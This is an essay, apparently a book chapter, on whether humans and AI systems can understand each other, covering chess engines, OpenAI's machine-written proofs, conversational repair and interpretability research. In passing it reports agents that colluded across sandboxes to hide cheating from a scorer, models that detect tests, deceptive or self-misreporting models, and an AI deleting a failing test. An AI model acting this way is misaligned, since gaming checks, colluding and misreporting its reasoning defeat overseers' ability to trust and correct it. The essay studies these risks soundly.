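People can know something useful about a mind even if they can't follow its thinking. The usual example is chess, and the point is often credited to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. If I could always predict a chess engine's next move, I could play that move myself and be as good as the engine. If it is much better than I am, I can't always predict its moves, but I can predict that it will beat me.

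This limit applies only to someone working unaided, since I could get every move from a second copy of the engine. It also doesn't stop me from understanding a move afterwards. Yampolskiy notes that an engine could justify a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves, and a player who couldn't have found that line might still be able to check it.

Predicting that the engine will win also requires knowing that it is trying to win. If its programmers had told it to lose as fast as possible, it would use the same skill to lose. People might be sure of an AGI's ability but not of its aims. They could then predict only that it would probably achieve its aims, whatever they were.

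Chess players already trust engines even when they can't make sense of the engines' moves, because the engines win. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the biologist Matthew Carter describes how quickly this happened. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 by only 3½ to 2½. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers in a tournament. But Carter says that after AlphaZero appeared in 2017, a human partner added nothing.

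That trust is reasonable, since anyone can see who won a game. Medicine sometimes works similarly. Carter points out that people have taken the diabetes drug metformin for over 70 years, although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. He worries that AI will produce science that people can't understand or use.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

Mathematicians faced a version of this problem on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the manuscripts cover 372 families of results and came from OpenAI's evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

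The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results in the remaining 719 manuscripts have Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the same percentage in late November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries most about the proofs no computer has checked.

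OpenAI had done better in August, when it released solutions to ten old problems. Lean programmers write "sorry" where a step is missing, and Quartz (2026) reports that none of the ten proofs contained the word.

Even correct results may be of little use to people who can't read them. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* that a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so incomprehensible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Not every reader had this experience. Infobae quotes Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, who found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

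A Lean proof allows mathematicians to accept a result without grasping why it is true. They still have to understand the checking program, which is much shorter than the proofs. They also have to understand the statement it has checked, because Lean can't check whether that statement has the same meaning as the manuscript's wording.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, shows how this can go wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues compared the written proof with the version checked in Lean and found that they didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But anyone who had studied the written proof to learn why the Lean version works would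 have been studying a different argument, much as Claude's explanation of its addition described a method it hadn't used.

Experts are doing similar checks on OpenAI's 1,147-page manuscript about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. A critical blog post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, says the published assessments mainly check whether the Lean version matches the claims made in words. It also disputes OpenAI's account of what the results mean for physics, a question Lean can't settle.

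This way of checking works for mathematics because people can state a theorem exactly. Nobody knows how to state in Lean that an AI will be honest with the man in the kitchen about his burn. Lean also checks only the proof, so mathematicians could confirm the proofs in all 719 manuscripts and still not know how the model found them.

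## Mutual understanding: how it is built and whether it is needed

A mathematician can check a proof in Lean without talking to its author. A man in his kitchen who asks an AI about a burn has no such tool for checking the advice, but he and the AI can ask each other what they meant. Exchanges like this can turn their separate models of each other into mutual understanding.

### How many layers of knowledge it takes

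Suppose a host texts a guest that dinner has moved to a restaurant, and the phone network sometimes loses messages. She gets the text, but he doesn't know that, so she replies "OK". If her reply arrives, he knows that she got his text, but she doesn't know that he knows, and may worry that he is waiting for her at home. He could confirm that he got her reply, but then he wouldn't know whether his confirmation had arrived. Whoever sends the last message is always unsure whether it arrived, so no number of messages would make them both certain.

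Philosophers say that a group has *common knowledge* of a fact if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Nobody can think an endless series of thoughts, so common knowledge may sound impossible. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis explained how ordinary people can have it. On his account, a group has common knowledge that X if some state of affairs A holds and meets three conditions:

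1. Everyone has reason to believe that A holds.
2. A indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that A holds.
3. A indicates to everyone that X.

When the guest passed the man some ice and he nodded, the exchange they had both just witnessed was A, and the fact that she knew his hand hurt was X. Each had a reason to believe X, a reason to believe that the other had a reason to believe X, and so on. They didn't have to think through Lewis's endless series, because it consists of reasons that people have whether or not they consider them.

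A conversation with an AI provides a weaker version of A. Both sides have the same text, but the AI can't see whether the person read its answer to the end, and the person may not know how much of a long conversation the AI is still using. Lewis also assumed that people draw similar conclusions from what they observe. The ice worked because both people knew what ice is for. If an AI draws different conclusions from the same words, the series may fail at the first step.

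Mutual understanding requires far fewer layers than common knowledge. The man and the guest must each be able to tell that the other understands them. Further layers matter mostly when two parties must act together and either would lose by acting alone, as when a guest might end up at a restaurant by herself.

### Common ground and repair

The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how people build mutual understanding in conversation. He used the term *common ground* for what speakers believe they share. It includes what they can both see, what they have already said to each other, and what they expect anyone from the same town or profession to know. In 1991, Clark and Susan Brennan argued that speakers try to establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes. For example, a listener can just nod at a remark about the weather but will repeat a phone number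 back to check it.

Common ground also makes conversation shorter. In a 1986 experiment by Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, one person in each pair described abstract figures, made from tangram pieces, to a partner who had to put them in order. The describers used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about eight by the sixth. For example, a long description of someone skating with both arms out became "the ice skater".

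*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with 18 tangram figures and OpenAI's GPT-5. People played with either another person or the AI, without being told which, and the AI also played with a copy of itself. Pairs of people and pairs of AIs formed conventions, but mixed pairs did not. Perhaps two people, or two copies of a model, find the same comparisons natural, while a person and a model have to work harder to find one that suits both. The researchers ran GPT-5 with little reasoning, so a newer model that reasoned for longer might do better.

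People also often misunderstand each other, and conversation works because they notice and fix these misunderstandings, a process linguists call *repair*. Mark Dingemanse and colleagues reported in 2015 that speakers of twelve languages asked for clarification about once every 1.4 minutes.

Suppose the man opens a new conversation with the AI the next morning and writes, "The burn's gone down a lot. Can I play tonight?" It says that football should be fine if he keeps the dressing dry. He sees that it has misunderstood "play" and explains that he is playing the piano. The AI corrects its model of him and asks whether he can spread his fingers. He replies that it should know, since he sent it a photograph last night. The AI now sees that he is wrong about what it can see. It tells him that it has no access to last night's conversation, so it couldn't judge from "gone down a lot" how bad the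 burn is now.

The man now corrects his understanding of the AI, because its "yes" was based on much less than he had thought. He describes a blister across his palm. The AI withdraws its advice and suggests that he show the hand to a pharmacist before he plays. He asks whether it said yes only because it assumed the burn was minor, and it confirms that it did.

Both repairs worked because a mistaken model led to an odd reply. If the cook had asked "Can I work tonight?", the AI might have pictured an office and said yes, and he would have had no reason to suspect a misunderstanding. The AI's last answer is the least trustworthy. He can test whether it remembers the photograph by asking what was in it, but he has no similar test for its account of why it said yes. That account may be as wrong as Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59.

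### An AI that helps people understand it

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose using this kind of exchange to study AI. They call methods that examine a network's internals *inspective*. In *agentic interpretability*, the AI builds a model of its user and uses that model to help the user build a better model of the AI.

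Mutual understanding is built over many turns of conversation. The AI tries to work out what the user already knows and where she is confused, then offers explanations she may not have thought to request. It uses her replies to decide what to try next. An AI that knew nothing about her would have to guess what she needed or explain everything at length. Kim and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks they can't quite do alone but can do with guidance. They imagine a talking AlphaZero that finds out a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, then sets puzzles to teach her one unfamiliar concept.

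Nobody can directly measure a user's mental model of an AI, so Kim and colleagues suggest testing her predictions. Let *x* be a request, *y* the AI's answer, and *f*(*x*, *y*) = *c* a fact about the pair, such as whether the AI would rate the answer as good. After a conversation with the AI, the user sees new cases and guesses *ĉ* for each. If her guesses matched *c* in 60 cases out of 100 before the conversation and 85 afterwards, she has learned something about what the AI considers good. Comparing two methods of explanation fairly would be harder, because each user's replies change the explanation she gets.

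Kim and colleagues acknowledge that conversation with an AI may give a user an incomplete understanding of it. Suppose an AI answers honestly about everything except one company. A user who never asks about that company could predict the AI's answers perfectly without discovering the exception. A researcher who examined the network might not find it either, but her search wouldn't be limited to what came up in conversation.

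The method also depends on the AI's cooperation, because an AI that knows what its user doesn't understand can use that knowledge to teach or mislead her. Kim and colleagues say that the method may be the wrong tool for a deceptive model, and that inspective methods may be better when the stakes are high.

Kim and colleagues' partial answer is "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while altering its internal states, much as surgeons talk to a patient during awake brain surgery. A lying model would have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see. This might expose false explanations, but researchers would struggle to tell which were lies. Models often fail to report changes that researchers have made to their activations, and Kim and colleagues say that models don't know why they behave as they do. An honest model could therefore also fail the test,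 out of ignorance.

The proposal is only a plan so far. Its most plausible use is teaching people concepts that a cooperative AI has and they lack, in cases where they can check their understanding by applying the concepts.

### Thought partners and attempts to measure understanding

*Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) sets three conditions for a machine that people could think with rather than merely use. The machine should understand its user's goals, false beliefs and limits. The user should be able to understand the machine. Both should also understand the world well enough to work from a shared picture of the task. This third condition goes beyond mutual understanding, because the man and the AI could understand each other perfectly and both be wrong about burns.

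Collins and colleagues doubt that training on more human data will reliably produce such a partner. They would rather build in an explicit model of the user, based on theories from cognitive science. One of these theories, published by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman in 2012, treats conversation as two people reasoning about each other. Suppose a blue plate, a blue bowl and a white plate are on the counter, and the man, who can use only one word to ask for something, says "blue". A listener who took the word literally would think the blue plate and the bowl equally likely. A listener who considered why he chose that word would guess the blue plate, because he could have asked for the bowl more clearly by saying "bowl", while no single word picks out the blue plate.

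The theory assumes that speakers choose each word in proportion to how well it would work on a literal listener. Someone who wants the blue plate would then say "blue" half the time, and someone who wants the bowl would say it a third of the time. If he was equally likely to want either, the probability that he wants the blue plate is

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5.

Thinking about the speaker raises the listener's confidence from 50% to 60%. This gain depends on the speaker choosing words the way the listener assumes, which is less certain when one of them is an AI.

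Few experiments have measured understanding in both directions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 68 people make burgers with an AI in a version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each person played with each of two AIs built on the language model GPT-4o mini, one of which had an extra component that inferred the player's intentions and adjusted to them. The researchers also varied who could send messages. The table gives the average of the players' best scores.

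| Who could send messages | Ordinary AI | AI that modelled the player |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the AI | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Having the AI model the player made no significant difference to the score, although it had helped when the AI's partner was a simple program. Teams did worst when both sides could send messages, probably because sending and reading them took attention away from the cooking. Most players who could send messages averaged less than one a game.

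The players did feel that the AI with the extra component understood them better, by about a third of a standard deviation, and that they understood it better, but by only half as much. They judged mostly by whether the AI did the jobs they had left undone. Nobody tested whether these feelings were correct.

*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) cites the burger experiment to support its view that collaboration doesn't require an AI to have a theory of mind, only a system in which both sides adapt. It says the key was improving people's understanding of the AI. The experiment only weakly supports this claim, since the improvement was very small and didn't raise scores.

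*TUX* (2026) proposes another measure, which compares how similarly a person and an AI place items under shared headings. But two strangers might sort everything identically and never know it. A better test would ask the person and the AI to predict each other's next moves, and then to say which of their own moves the other would predict wrongly. Only the second task measures whether each can tell when the other understands them.

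### Horvitz and West's warning

In June 2026, *Science* published an editorial by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL. They argue that people's understanding of AI is shrinking while AI's understanding of people grows. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* describes the trends behind this change.

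AI systems increasingly design and improve other AI systems, so people may see better results without knowing what produced them. Horvitz and West want systems that contribute to their own development to provide explanations and evidence that people can examine. AI agents also communicate more with one another, and their messages could drift away from human language and reasoning, so Horvitz and West recommend studying groups of agents and encouraging them to communicate in ways people can follow. Models may also detect a test and give the answers the tester expects, so Horvitz and West would supplement standard benchmarks with tests that look more like real use.

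Assistants that stay with a person for a long time can learn what he fears and how much he needs to belong. Studies disagree about how much a detailed record of someone improves predictions about him, so this danger is less certain than the others. But the imbalance in understanding could grow even if the AI learned slowly, because a company can replace the model behind an assistant overnight and keep the notes on the user, who would then have to start learning about the new model.

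Horvitz and West think even partial understanding can help people catch risks early, and they don't demand full understanding. They also worry that people will stop caring how AI works. Their remedies would help, but an AI's explanation can be wrong, and agents can write readable messages that leave out what matters. Someone would still have to compare these explanations and messages with what the systems do and, where possible, with their internal states.

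### Safety and trust

People live safely with many minds they barely understand. A dog's owner doesn't know what the smells on a lamp post mean to the dog. A bank's customers can't say how it reaches its decisions, and perhaps no single employee can either. A bank is a fair comparison because an organised group can be an agent in its own right, as Chai and Railton (2025) note in *Agency in Humans and AI*. People trust both the dog and the bank because of their records, and also because the dog is trained and the bank is bound by law.

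*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) proposes a similar standard for AGI. An agent has *bounded alignment* if almost everyone it affects finds its behaviour acceptable almost always, though not necessarily the best possible. Minai argues that people should expect no more of an AGI than they do of well-behaved humans and trained animals. A useful AGI would need independence, creativity and the ability to change its plans, which would also allow it to deceive and disobey. He concludes that perfect alignment is impossible even in principle.

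However, dogs and banks are easier to live with than an AGI would be. A dog shares many of our drives, usually growls before it bites, and isn't very powerful. A bank is made up of people whom a regulator can question. The failures of different dogs or banks are also partly independent, whereas a million copies of one model could all make the same mistake when they encounter the same new situation.

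Minai accepts much of this. He expects AGI to be far more inscrutable than animals, and his first principle is that designers should enable humans and AGIs to have adequate theories of mind for each other. He lowers the standard for behaviour but still seeks mutual understanding, which he hopes to achieve by making AGI more like a living creature, including in its drives. This might make an AGI easier to understand but also more dangerous, because the drives he describes in animals include self-preservation and dominance-seeking.

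The best argument that safety requires understanding is that good behaviour can hide bad aims. If an assistant's raters have been right so far, a long record of good answers can't show whether it wants to tell the truth or wants their approval, and the record is an even poorer guide to how it will behave in new situations. Yet Chai and Railton point out that people give AI agents autonomy because they can't specify every step in advance, and that this autonomy reduces human oversight.

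METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants companies to look for the causes of incidents as well as count them. It wants to know which "motives" led to serious misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Greenblatt's (2026) *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of METR and Redwood Research's August report, states that the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face wrongly believed an automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating. The people who had put the agents in separate sandboxes evidently didn't expect them to work together to hide their cheating.

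For safety, people need to know what an AI is aiming at, and the AI needs to know what people want. It is less clear whether the AI should also know how well people understand it. A cooperative AI could use that knowledge to correct their mistakes, but a hostile one would know what they were likely to miss. Until people can tell whether an AI is cooperative or hostile, they may be safer if they understand it better than it realizes.

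### Cooperation

Cooperation often requires very little understanding. Drivers in Britain need only expect one another to keep left. Lewis analysed such conventions in terms of common knowledge, but that knowledge is mostly about what people do and prefer in one kind of situation. A shepherd and a sheepdog can move a flock with a few whistles. The burger teams scored no better when the AI modelled its partner.

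But all of these are familiar tasks with clear goals. If a lamb gets its head stuck in a fence, the shepherd has no whistle for it, and the dog can't work out what he would want. The guest at the dinner had no instructions either, but she fetched the ice because she understood what the man needed. Collins and colleagues make the same point about programming, where a good partner has to infer what the programmer is trying to build. If someone asks an AI to make a failing test pass, the AI can follow the instruction by deleting the test, but the person wants working software.

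The programmer also has to understand the AI well enough to know which jobs to give it. If each can tell what the other has misunderstood, they can fix a mistake with one question instead of discovering it a week later. Mutual understanding matters more when the work is less predictable, but it doesn't have to extend beyond the work. The two can build good software even if the programmer never learns whether the AI feels anything.

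### Whether an AI has interests that matter morally

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that how we treat animals should depend on whether they can suffer, not on whether they can reason or talk. If he was right, an AI could have interests that matter morally without understanding people at all. Newborn babies have such interests, though they understand almost nothing about the adults who care for them. Having these interests therefore doesn't require mutual understanding, and people can recognise them without it, as they do when a dog yelps.

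However, the evidence that works for a dog doesn't work well for an AI. A dog's nervous system resembles ours, and it doesn't learn to yelp from descriptions of pain. A language model can learn from human writing to reproduce the behaviour we use as evidence of feeling, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the *gaming problem*. People therefore need to know more about how an AI works than about how a dog does.

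How much more understanding is needed depends on what gives a being interests. If only conscious beings have interests, people face Nagel's problem of knowing what it is like to be another being, which conversation may never solve. Some philosophers think that having goals of one's own could be enough without consciousness. Interpretive understanding would then reveal much more about an AI's interests, because researchers can study its goals without knowing what it is like to be the AI.

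Even if people were sure that an AI had interests, they might not recognize them as easily as they recognize that a dog scratching at the door wants to go out. Minai points out that an AGI may be able to copy its mind and need not age or die as animals do. It might therefore not care about being switched off, although a person who imagines being an AI will probably assume that it fears this. Or it might care greatly about something that would never occur to a human. Asking it would help only if it understood the question and could report its own states accurately, but an AI that understood people that well would also know which answer was most likely to win their sympathy.
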